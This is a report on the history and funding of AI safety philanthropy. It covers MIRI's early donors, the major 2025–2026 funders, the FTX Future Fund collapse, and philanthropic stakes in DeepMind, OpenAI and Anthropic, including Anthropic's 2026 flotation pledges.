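Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who paid for much of its early work. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it began accepting donations the following April, and Peter Thiel became a major supporter in the winter of 2005–06, when he matched other donations up to $100,000. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists total donations of $1.63 million from Thiel's foundation and almost exactly the same amount from Jaan Tallinn. These were large sums for an organisation whose 2009 budget was under $600,000.

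*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* reports that in 2014 MIRI and Bostrom's institute in Oxford still did almost all the work on AI safety, and spent $1.75 million between them. In January 2015 Elon Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for a global research programme, as Galef announced in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (2015). That was nearly six times what the field had spent the year before.

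The institute then chose 37 research teams to share about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of this, and Musk's gift covered the rest. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes, though together they spent perhaps $6.6 million.

Open Philanthropy, rather than Musk, became the field's regular funder. Its grants to MIRI grew quickly, from $500,000 in 2016 to $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million in 2020. It has given MIRI $15.9 million in total, nearly ten times what Thiel's foundation gave.

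Cryptocurrency was the other big source. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an anonymous Ethereum investor first among its largest donors, ahead of Open Philanthropy. That investor gave $15.6 million in 2021 alone. In the same year Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth $665 million, more than all known funders together gave to AI safety in 2025. But the institute's published grants for 2025 total only $7.08 million, so a large gift to one organisation does not necessarily mean much money for others.

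### Who gives now

The figures below are from Manifund, in millions of dollars, as of November 1, 2026. The last column shows whether each funder grew out of effective altruism or the rationalist community.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Roots in either movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Yes |
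| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Yes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Unclear |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Unclear |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | No |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | Unclear |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund (2025: Long-Term Future Fund) | 1.2 | 4 | Yes |
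| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Many of the figures in the 2026 column are targets or guesses. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate based on its statement in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. Longview has taken down a page that said it aimed to move $200 million, and now promises only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger" than 2025. Astralis had raised more than $60 million by August and hoped to reach about $100 million. The GTR figure is one year's share of €50 million that the German technology investor Jan Beckers has promised over three to seven years.

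Some money appears in the table twice. BlueDot makes grants and is partly funded by a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the Tactical Opportunities Fund sends some of its money through Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $2 million to Lightcone Commons as it closed. The traceable overlaps probably add up to less than $20 million in 2026, about 1% of the total.

A bigger problem is that some rows include money for other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees by subject and found that 86% of the money went to AI. Macroscopic's $100 million also has to cover animal welfare. Longview also works on nuclear weapons, and its statements variously put its 2025 giving at over $50 million, over $60 million and over $75 million. These figures differ partly because the statements date from different months and cover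 different things.

The table also leaves out many donors. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth just over $1 million, mostly for testing AI models and coordinating policy groups. Manifund's larger database, Trace, tracks $3.5 billion of AI safety funding from more than 800 funders, with grants dating back to 2007. But Manifund fills in its best guesses for funders that don't report their donations.

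Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) put climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion a year and estimated that this was about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for 2024, which is hard to reconcile with Manifund's total of $566 million for 2025, when the largest funder had doubled its spending. The two counts must use different definitions of AI safety or include different donors.

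Only the OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences clearly have no roots in either movement. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy fund academic research in many sciences, and much of their AI money goes toward making AI more useful. The two foundations supplied about 2% of the 2025 total and may supply 15% in 2026, but nearly all of the 2026 share depends on the OpenAI Foundation's unpublished grants.

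Three others are harder to classify. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, started the Tactical Opportunities Fund. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors and refuses gifts from major AI companies and their employees. Beckers made his money as an investor, but his foundation has supported Apollo Research, a safety group that the Survival and Flourishing Fund also backs. New donors often fund organisations that older donors helped to build.

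### Why Coefficient Giving's totals differ

Coefficient Giving has published several sets of figures for its AI work, and mixing them up leads to badly wrong estimates of how fast that work has grown.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety alone | $46 million | $157 million | no figure |
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
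| Public list: Navigating Transformative AI Fund | no figure | $324 million | $241 million so far |
| Public list: that fund plus the fund for other catastrophic-risk opportunities | no figure | $409 million | $287 million so far |

The first row covers AI safety research and comes from the chief executive's annual letter. The second adds computer security and the training of new people, so it better measures how much the organisation has expanded. Subtracting the first row from the second suggests that security and training grew from $122 million to $194 million. Technical research grew much faster, rising from about a quarter of the combined amount to nearly half.

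The last two rows count grants that have appeared in a public database. Manifund added the two funds together for its table, so Coefficient Giving's entry for 2025 is $409 million, not $351 million. The second fund also pays for events and programmes on catastrophic risks in general, so the higher number includes some work that is only partly about AI.

The database also omits a lot of spending. A reader of Jacco's *Historical EA funding data* (2025) thought it might lack up to half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks. The 2026 data is clearly incomplete. In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building, more than the database lists for both funds together in the first ten months of the year. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever is also missing. Entries also change after publication. The 2025 total for the second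 fund fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks in autumn 2026.

Commitments often cover several years. If Coefficient Giving approves $70 million over two years, all of it can count towards 2026 even though the grantee spends half of it later. The expected $1 billion in commitments therefore overstates how much AI safety groups will spend in 2026. It is still a real change of pace. As late as March, Coefficient Giving had warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time creating organisations that could absorb more money in 2027 and 2028.

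### What the money buys

The largest grants of 2026 went to research organisations:

| Grantee | Amount | Period | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | not stated | Alignment theory and experiments |
| Redwood Research | over $70 million | two years | Control of AI systems that may have bad aims |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | three years | Public data on AI progress |
| Kairos | $50 million | two years | Bringing people into the field |

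Coefficient Giving has granted $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that wants either to find methods that give much stronger assurance that an AI is aligned or to show why this is hard. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Its researchers will pay to run existing AI models that help them with mathematical reasoning, and will rent processors for small and medium-sized experiments. They do not plan to train large models. Part of the grant is for Resolution to pass on to researchers elsewhere.

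The condition on the last $52 million is sensible, since nobody yet knows whether a new organisation can hire enough good theorists to use it. But $108 million guaranteed at the start is a very large bet on one team. For comparison, the whole field spent perhaps $6.6 million in 2016.

Redwood will use its grant to expand its research on control. Epoch collects data on AI models, computing and performance that companies have little commercial reason to publish themselves. It is now roughly tripling its capacity and adding research on the economics of AI. Its new grant is more than double the total it received from Coefficient Giving over the previous four years.

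Field-building money pays for courses, mentors and student groups. Kairos started in 2024 by supporting university groups and now also plans to start new organisations. ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. It received its first $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019, when it was a side project of students connected with Stanford. MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and now takes around 100 at a time, several times a year.

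Policy money goes to think tanks and advocates, usually in smaller amounts. Coefficient Giving has funded work on AI hardware and model security at RAND and the Center for a New American Security. Founders Pledge's five grants in 2026 included $200,000 for a team to measure how well AI models can manipulate people, to give the European Union's AI Office evidence when it gained enforcement powers in August. A small donor can fund an entire project of that size.

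Some of the growth also goes to higher spending per researcher, so tripling the field's budget will not triple the number of researchers. Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to budget for better salaries and more computing because they have to compete with AI companies for staff. Some of the people it wants to hire as grantmakers could earn millions of dollars a year at those companies. Resolution says it pays well above what universities and nonprofits usually offer, though it cannot match the shares that companies give their staff.

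### Compared with governments and AI companies

Governments also fund safety work, but their known programmes are small. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, which tests new models. The US Congress gave the American equivalent up to $10 million in its first budget. The National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, and a quarter of that came from Open Philanthropy.

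The Alignment Project, UK AISI's fund for outside researchers, also mixes public and private money. UK AISI announced that support had reached £27 million (about $36 million) when it named the first 60 grantees. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company contributed $7.5 million. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution alone is more than four times the size of the fund.

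Philanthropists therefore probably pay for more research on catastrophic risks from AI than governments do. The comparison is uncertain because public grants for computer science also support work on reliability and security that isn't labelled AI safety. The totals also exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. A rough estimate of that spending in 2023, based on guessed staff numbers and salaries, is $32 million for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the smaller company Conjecture. Their safety teams have become much larger since then.

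The gap with the companies' capital spending is much wider. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion in 2025 on buildings and equipment, largely data centres for AI. They spent the equivalent of Manifund's 2025 total for AI safety about every twelve hours. This gap shows why grantees struggle to compete for researchers and computing. It doesn't show how much safety work would be enough, since a theorist needs far less equipment than a company that serves a billion users.

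### Dependence on one funder

Coefficient Giving's share of the known total was 72% in 2025 and should be about 54% in 2026. The fall depends mostly on other funders' plans. If the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis give only half of what Manifund expects, the share will be about 65%.

The other funders in the table gave $157 million in 2025. To replace Coefficient Giving, they would have had to give another $409 million, about 2.6 times what they gave. Even in 2026 they would have to more than double their giving, and no group with a large grant from Coefficient Giving can count on such an increase.

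Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, so the field depends on one couple as much as on one organisation. Tuna told Stanford PACS that they are approaching a "spend-down rate", at which they would eventually use up their fortune. That brings more money now, but the field will need other donors later.

A dominant funder's mistakes can also affect the whole field. By its own account, Coefficient Giving was slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more productive, and in 2024 it spent only $46 million on that research. It was glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund had been supporting such work in the meantime. But that fund gave an estimated $15 million in 2025, and it can make up for only a little of an error by a funder nearly thirty times its size.

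Coefficient Giving recognizes these problems and advises more than 20 individual donors on AI safety. It claims it can usually offer them grants that do 2 to 5 times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It was recruiting donors when it made this claim, but the reasoning is plausible. Good Ventures declines some promising grants, and some groups need money from other sources. A conservative think tank, for example, is more persuasive to conservative politicians if conservatives fund it.

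Many groups also want Good Ventures to provide only a minority of their income. Suppose a group will accept at most half, and has $1 million from Good Ventures and $1 million from others. If another donor gives $200,000, the group can accept $200,000 more from Good Ventures, raising its income by up to $400,000. If an outside donor instead withdraws $200,000, the group must also give up $200,000 from Good Ventures or exceed its limit. In 2017, Open Philanthropy similarly aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

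Diversifying funding is harder than a list of sponsors suggests. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five main supporters of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, and says that having several helps FAR.AI stay independent and survive changes in funding. One of the five is Coefficient Giving, and another, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is a Coefficient Giving grantee. A third is a fund that AI companies set up in 2023, which now appears to be winding down.

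Small donors cannot fill the gap either. A public fund run by Longview Philanthropy collected $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, an average of about $690 each. That is less than half a percent of Coefficient Giving's figure for the year. Longview is now closing the fund.

Other donors have dropped out with little notice. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced that it would give $20 million a year to AI safety. It does not seem to have given the money, and the plan is no longer on its website.

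### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022 the field seemed to have a second donor as rich as Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried. He had gone into finance to earn money for charity after meeting MacAskill as a student, and then founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His trading firm, Alameda Research, had already given MIRI $132,226. In February 2022 his foundation launched the Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Nick Beckstead left Open Philanthropy to run it, and MacAskill was one of its advisers.

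The Future Fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million to 262 grants and investments, and by September about $160 million. These commitments covered pandemics, economic growth and much else, with roughly $20 million for AI safety by June and $32 million by August. The largest AI safety grant was $5 million for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, was to receive $1.5 million for alignment theory, and a summer course in machine learning safety was to receive $490,000.

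In early November customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX, and the exchange could not pay. It had secretly lent their money to Alameda, and about $8 billion was missing. The Future Fund's staff resigned on November 10 and wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

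Grantees who had been promised money but not yet paid lost it. Some had already hired staff, left a job or turned down another funder. It is unclear how much of the $160 million grantees had received by then, so the exact total of unpaid grants is unknown.

FTX's creditors might also want money back from grantees who had already been paid. American bankruptcy law lets an estate reclaim certain payments made in the 90 days before the filing. For transfers connected with fraud, it can go back two years or more, even if the recipient knew nothing about the fraud. A charity that received a grant in May and spent it on salaries by October could still face a claim. The safest course was to leave any remaining money unspent, but this stopped the work almost as much as losing the money would have.

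Several organisations gave money back or came under pressure to do so:

- Effective Ventures, then the parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to pay the estate about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.
- The Alignment Research Center, a safety group founded by Paul Christiano, said it would return its $1.25 million because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors.
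- The Center for AI Safety had received $6.5 million, and the estate went to court in 2023 to get records of the payments.

Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees stranded by the Future Fund's closure, but it paused most of its new longtermist commitments while it decided how much to raise its standards. It was becoming more selective because the Future Fund was gone and its own assets had shrunk, just as more applicants needed funding. Tallinn's fund also offered faster grants, but it was far smaller.

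The figure of $32 million for AI safety understates the loss, because people had founded organisations and changed careers expecting hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A careful grantee could have noticed that the donor's wealth was mostly in volatile cryptocurrency and kept some money in reserve, but hardly anyone could have discovered that FTX was using its customers' deposits. Even the Future Fund's staff, who knew the donor better than any applicant did, had not discovered it.

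Money a grantee has already received is safer than money a donor has promised, and having two donors protects a grantee less than it seems to if both fortunes depend on the same market. The gifts that AI safety groups now expect from people with shares in AI companies carry the same risk.

### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

Good Ventures' partial withdrawal was orderly and lawful, and involved much less money. In June 2024 it announced that it would stop funding a few subjects and stop expanding into new ones. Open Philanthropy estimated that the excluded subjects made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. The main programmes, including AI safety, continued, but a group that worked mostly on an excluded subject could lose its largest source of income.

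Good Ventures never published a full list of what it would not fund. Grantees and Open Philanthropy's staff gradually made clear that it had ruled out some projects in the rationalist community, as well as work on the possible sentience of digital minds and the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates. It also seems to have ruled out some conservative policy work. The following year Coefficient Giving confirmed that certain conservative groups working on AI policy "may not be a good fit for Good Ventures", and said that the limits had shifted over time.

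Moskovitz explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that every unusual grant could take time and energy to defend, and could damage his reputation and therefore his other projects. He declined to list the excluded subjects because he thought each further detail would give critics something else to attack.

Moskovitz's concern is understandable, since the public tends to hold a billionaire responsible for everything a grantee says, and he had no duty to support any of these groups. But keeping the list private made it harder for grantees to plan. An organisation that has to guess whether it is excluded may waste months on a proposal instead of looking for other donors, or drop a good project unnecessarily.

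Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley, was one of the best-known groups to lose Good Ventures' support. It had also accepted money from FTX and had to settle a claim from the FTX estate. At the end of 2024 its head, Oliver Habryka, asked the public for $3 million to keep it going. He also warned that groups still funded by Good Ventures would avoid the excluded subjects for fear of losing their grants.

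This indirect effect is hard to measure because groups rarely announce that they have dropped a subject, but the incentive to drop one is strong. If Good Ventures provides 50% of a group's budget and a project on digital minds would use 5%, the group would be taking a large risk for a small piece of work. The risk would depend largely on whether the funder objects only to paying for the project or to supporting anyone who does it.

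Other donors replaced some of the money. Longview opened a private fund for work on digital sentience, and Macroscopic lists the welfare of AI systems among its interests. Modest gifts to the excluded subjects could also achieve an unusually large amount, because good projects had suddenly lost their usual funder. But most of these donors want to choose projects themselves and do not take open applications, so a small group outside their networks may never meet them.

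Meanwhile, total funding for AI safety rose sharply, so the withdrawal did not show in the field's overall budget. A group that works on an unpopular subject needs at least one donor who likes that subject, and more funding elsewhere in the field does not help it.

Moskovitz has since begun funding these circles again through two schemes in which evaluators recommend the grants, which may make it easier for him to support a project without personally answering for it. In 2026 he tentatively offered about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, the platform Habryka had just started, and up to $10 million over its first year if it went well. He also paid for nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. Groups that lost Good Ventures' support in 2024 can compete for his money again through these schemes, but they have to persuade a new set of evaluators each time,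 while Redwood and Epoch can plan two or three years ahead.

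## Grants, shares and fortunes in the companies building AGI

Donors who feared AGI also helped fund the companies trying to build it. They bought shares in DeepMind, gave OpenAI $30 million, and supplied most of the first $704 million Anthropic raised. They usually hoped to make a company more careful, or at least to see what it was doing. OpenAI and Anthropic are now so valuable that their shares could pay for far more AI safety work than philanthropists have ever funded. If they do, the people who check AI companies may come to depend on those companies' success.

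### DeepMind's early investors

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when few investors took AGI seriously. Hassabis and Legg spoke that year at the Singularity Summit, the conference Yudkowsky had started with Kurzweil and Thiel. They got to know Thiel there, and his venture capital firm became one of DeepMind's first backers. Tallinn and Musk invested too.

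Thiel's firm wanted a financial return. Tallinn wanted people who worried about safety to have a say as shareholders, and hoped his money would replace money from investors who did not care about it. Musk said in 2014 that he had wanted to keep an eye on the technology.

Small shareholders can rarely stop a sale. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for between $400 million and $650 million, the early investors lost whatever influence their shares had given them. DeepMind's founders had made an ethics board a condition of the deal. They later spent years asking for more legal independence, until Google ended the talks in 2021.

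### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

Musk, Sam Altman and others launched OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, partly because they did not want Google to control AGI. OpenAI then asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy replied with a bigger proposal, which it explained in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). It would give $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. The money was a grant, so Open Philanthropy got no shares.

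Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the work the money paid for. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two leading organisations openly working towards transformative AI. It thought that if such AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that only studied the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research and for serious study of future policy problems.

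OpenAI at first stressed spreading AI as widely as possible, while Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might need to stay secret. By 2017, Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreements with OpenAI, but it expected new ones.

The grant was sixty times what Open Philanthropy had given MIRI the year before. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that it was larger than all the funder's other AI safety grants combined. OpenAI's backers had announced pledges of $1 billion, so Hoffman doubted that OpenAI needed the money. He thought the real benefit to OpenAI was the endorsement of a respected safety funder. But donors never paid most of those pledges. OpenAI's nonprofit received about $130 million in total donations, nearly a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy's grant. The money therefore mattered more than Hoffman supposed, which makes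 it harder to argue that the grant bought a board seat without speeding up OpenAI's research.

Karnofsky also had close personal ties to OpenAI. Two of its researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it announced the grant, so readers could discount its judgement of OpenAI's leaders, whom it called "highly value-aligned with us".

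It also promised to ask, at the end of the three years, whether the partnership had changed anything OpenAI did. Defenders of the grant say that Karnofsky got OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that one director's influence is hard to isolate. He left the board in 2021. By then Dario and Daniela Amodei had left OpenAI and founded a competitor, Anthropic, with five colleagues. Karnofsky was married to Daniela, Anthropic's president.

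### Anthropic's first investors

The founders set up Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. People from the effective altruist and rationalist world led its first two rounds of investment:

| Date | Amount | Lead investor | Other investors included |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn | Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt, Center for Emerging Risk Research |
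| April 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried | Tallinn, Center for Emerging Risk Research, other FTX executives |

The Center for Emerging Risk Research is now Macroscopic, one of the larger AI safety funders.

Anthropic said the first round would pay for research on making large AI systems steerable, interpretable and robust, and the second for the computing needed to test and improve the safety of large models. Anthropic had to build large models before it could study them, and it could also sell them. Tallinn was uneasy about this. In 2023 he said it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that Anthropic was also a case of proliferation.

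About $500 million of the second round came from FTX, which collapsed seven months later. Its bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion and used the money to repay creditors. By then Amazon and Google had invested billions, and the original investors soon accounted for only a small share of the funding. Anthropic (2025) announced a $13 billion round in September 2025, led by the investment firm ICONIQ, at a valuation of $183 billion.

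### OpenAI's board crisis

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Two of the four had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner, who joined the board after Karnofsky left, had worked at Open Philanthropy. Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of the British branch of Effective Ventures. The other two were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. Neither belonged to the movement, though D'Angelo was also a director of Moskovitz's software company, Asana.

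Most of the evidence suggests that the quarrel at OpenAI was about honesty, although many commentators concluded that effective altruists had tried to stop AGI. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days, said the directors had not acted because of any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the new board, blamed a breakdown in trust and ruled out concern about product safety or the pace of development. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct, much of it based on material from OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati.

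But the quarrel was partly about safety. Toner said that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. During the crisis, the directors asked Dario Amodei whether he would take over OpenAI and merge it with Anthropic. He declined, but the request makes it easier to understand why people suspected an effective altruist plot.

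Dismissing Altman took four directors' votes, so Toner's and McCauley's were necessary but not sufficient. Nobody has produced evidence that Open Philanthropy told Toner or McCauley what to do.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. They were loyal to Altman, and many also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. Open Philanthropy had paid for a say in OpenAI's governance in 2017. Six years later, the board had full legal power to dismiss Altman but could not uphold its decision against opposition from the staff and Microsoft.

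### Did the money make AGI safer, or only bring it sooner?

Critics can describe this history as a chain of events that began when early investors gave DeepMind money and respectability, at a time when AGI research had little of either. Fear of Google's control over DeepMind then led to OpenAI, and distrust within OpenAI led to Anthropic. Each company's founders intended it to be the careful one, but it became another competitor. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, because he had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind find funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI.

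Safety research may have helped speed up AI development. Christiano and his colleagues developed training on human preferences partly to make AI do what people want. The same technique made language models helpful enough to sell, and ChatGPT depended on it. If safety researchers mainly needed more time, work that started a commercial race could have done them more harm than good.

Defenders reply that AGI was coming anyway, because progress depended on cheaper chips, the text of the internet and a model design that Google published in 2017, and rich companies would have combined these without help from philanthropists. They argue that since someone will build the technology, it is better to have cautious people among those who do. A leading AI company can study the most capable models, develop cheap safeguards for others to adopt and try out rules that governments could later impose. In September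 2023, for example, Anthropic promised to strengthen its safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and within a year OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies. Critics answer that Anthropic later weakened its policy, for instance by removing a commitment to plan for pauses.

Whether donors brought AGI closer depends on what would have happened without their money, and the answer probably differs between the companies. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, over thirty times Open Philanthropy's grant, so OpenAI would very likely have grown large without the grant. The case is stronger for Anthropic, because FTX alone supplied about 70% of its first $704 million. Anthropic's founders had helped to build GPT-3 and could probably have found other backers, but perhaps later and on worse terms.

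Even if one more competitor were proven to speed up AGI, its net effect could still be good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it brings AGI forward by six months, and that each extra year of preparation lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. The competitor would then have to lower the risk by more than half a percentage point in other ways to do more good than harm. Nobody has measured these quantities, and people who know the companies well disagree even about whether the net effect is good.

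### Why Carlsmith went to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, after almost seven years there studying the danger from AI. He went to help write the document that describes the character and values Anthropic wants its AI model, Claude, to have. He thought this might be his best way to help, but he was not confident of it.

He accepted much of the case against going. He put the chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and thought that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He also thought that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and he would support a properly designed global restraint on building it. He thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wished he were more confident that it would do so.

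Carlsmith joined Anthropic anyway because other companies will continue whether or not he works at one. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. He also did not think his choice depended on Anthropic being good for the world overall, since a person can do useful safety work inside a harmful organisation. He took seriously the objection that Claude's written values may matter little if the real danger comes from AI systems that disobey their instructions. Another objection was that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's best people, and he accepted that he was adding to this problem.

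He agreed with Anthropic that he could write freely about AI as long as he made clear that he spoke for himself, but that he needed the company's approval for anything he wrote about his work there. When a reader objected to his taking shares, he replied that the conflict of interest was real. He planned to accept the shares for the time being, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and freedom, and to reconsider once he knew the job better.

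### Anthropic's flotation and its pledges

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at a record value of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders had promised, when they started the company, to give away 80% of their equity. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued that pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. At that price, the founders' shares were worth about $140 billion, and carrying out the pledge would leave them with about $28 billion, or an average of $4 billion each.

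Employees can also pledge shares to charity, and Anthropic matches their pledges. For relatively early employees, it donates three shares for each one pledged, on up to half of their equity. If an early employee with 1,000 shares pledges 500, Anthropic adds 1,500 and charities get 2,000. For later employees, the match is one to one on up to a quarter of their equity, so the same holding would produce up to 500 shares for charity. About half the staff take part, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). Many of the 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

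Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) also proposed, in October, a Public Benefit Fund with 5% of the company's shares. The board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion and the company grew to $2.25 trillion, the board could raise the fund's stake from 5% to 7%, and the fund's value would rise from $75 billion to about $158 billion.

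Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes a passage saying that, with the fund, Anthropic expected to dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good. The last two rows of the table are approximate because they rely on applying that share to the flotation price and finding the staff's part by subtraction.

| Commitment | Share of Anthropic | Value at $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 5% | $75 billion |
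| Founders' pledge | 7.5% | $112 billion |
| Staff pledges and matching | about 7.5% | about $113 billion |
| Total | about 20% | about $300 billion |

The fund differs from the other two commitments because it will be a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. When Anthropic announced the plan, stockholders had yet to approve it, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported that nobody had decided who would receive the money or how the fund would be governed. Anthropic said the fund might help workers who lose out to AI, and ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. The company intends to keep its AI safety research in-house, where it also has commercial value, so the fund may do little for independent AI safety groups.

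### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which holds about 26% of the company and appoints its board. Olson puts the stake at about $130 billion, while another estimate, from May 2026, is $220 billion. The lower figure implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion, which matches its valuation at the time of the reorganisation. The higher figure implies about $850 billion, which is closer to the valuation at which investors bought shares in 2026.

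The Foundation has spent very little of this so far. Its first large set of grants, in late 2025, gave about $40 million to some 200 American community nonprofits, none of it for AI safety research. It has promised to give $1 billion by the end of 2026, less than 1% of its stake on either valuation. Its "AI resilience" programme covers defences against biological and cyber attacks, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. In June it was finalising more than $130 million in grants under this programme, and Manifund found no way for outside groups to apply.

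Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the programme. He knows the technology well, but a group that wants to investigate OpenAI's failures would have to ask one of the company's founders for money. The Foundation also cannot easily become a detached owner, because its wealth and its authority over OpenAI come from the same shares.

### How $370 billion becomes $37 billion a year

Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, drew wide attention to this money with a short calculation. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, wrote six months before Anthropic's flotation. Her estimate goes roughly like this:

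1. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $220 billion.
2. Pledges by Anthropic's founders and staff, with matching, bring the total to about $370 billion, so they account for roughly $150 billion.
3. If the owners spend 10% of the total each year, they will give about $37 billion a year.

That would add a little over 6% to American charitable giving, which is around $600 billion a year. It would be four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. If only 5% of it went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.85 billion a year, as much as Manifund expects all funders to give in 2026.

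The spending rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, and Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving debated it in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. Reich said that even very rich people have historically given only 1% to 1.5% a year. American private foundations generally have to pay out 5%. The same $370 billion produces very different sums at these rates:

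| Share spent each year | Annual giving |
|---|---|
| 1% | $3.7 billion |
| 1.5% | $5.6 billion |
| 5% | $18.5 billion |
| 10% | $37 billion |

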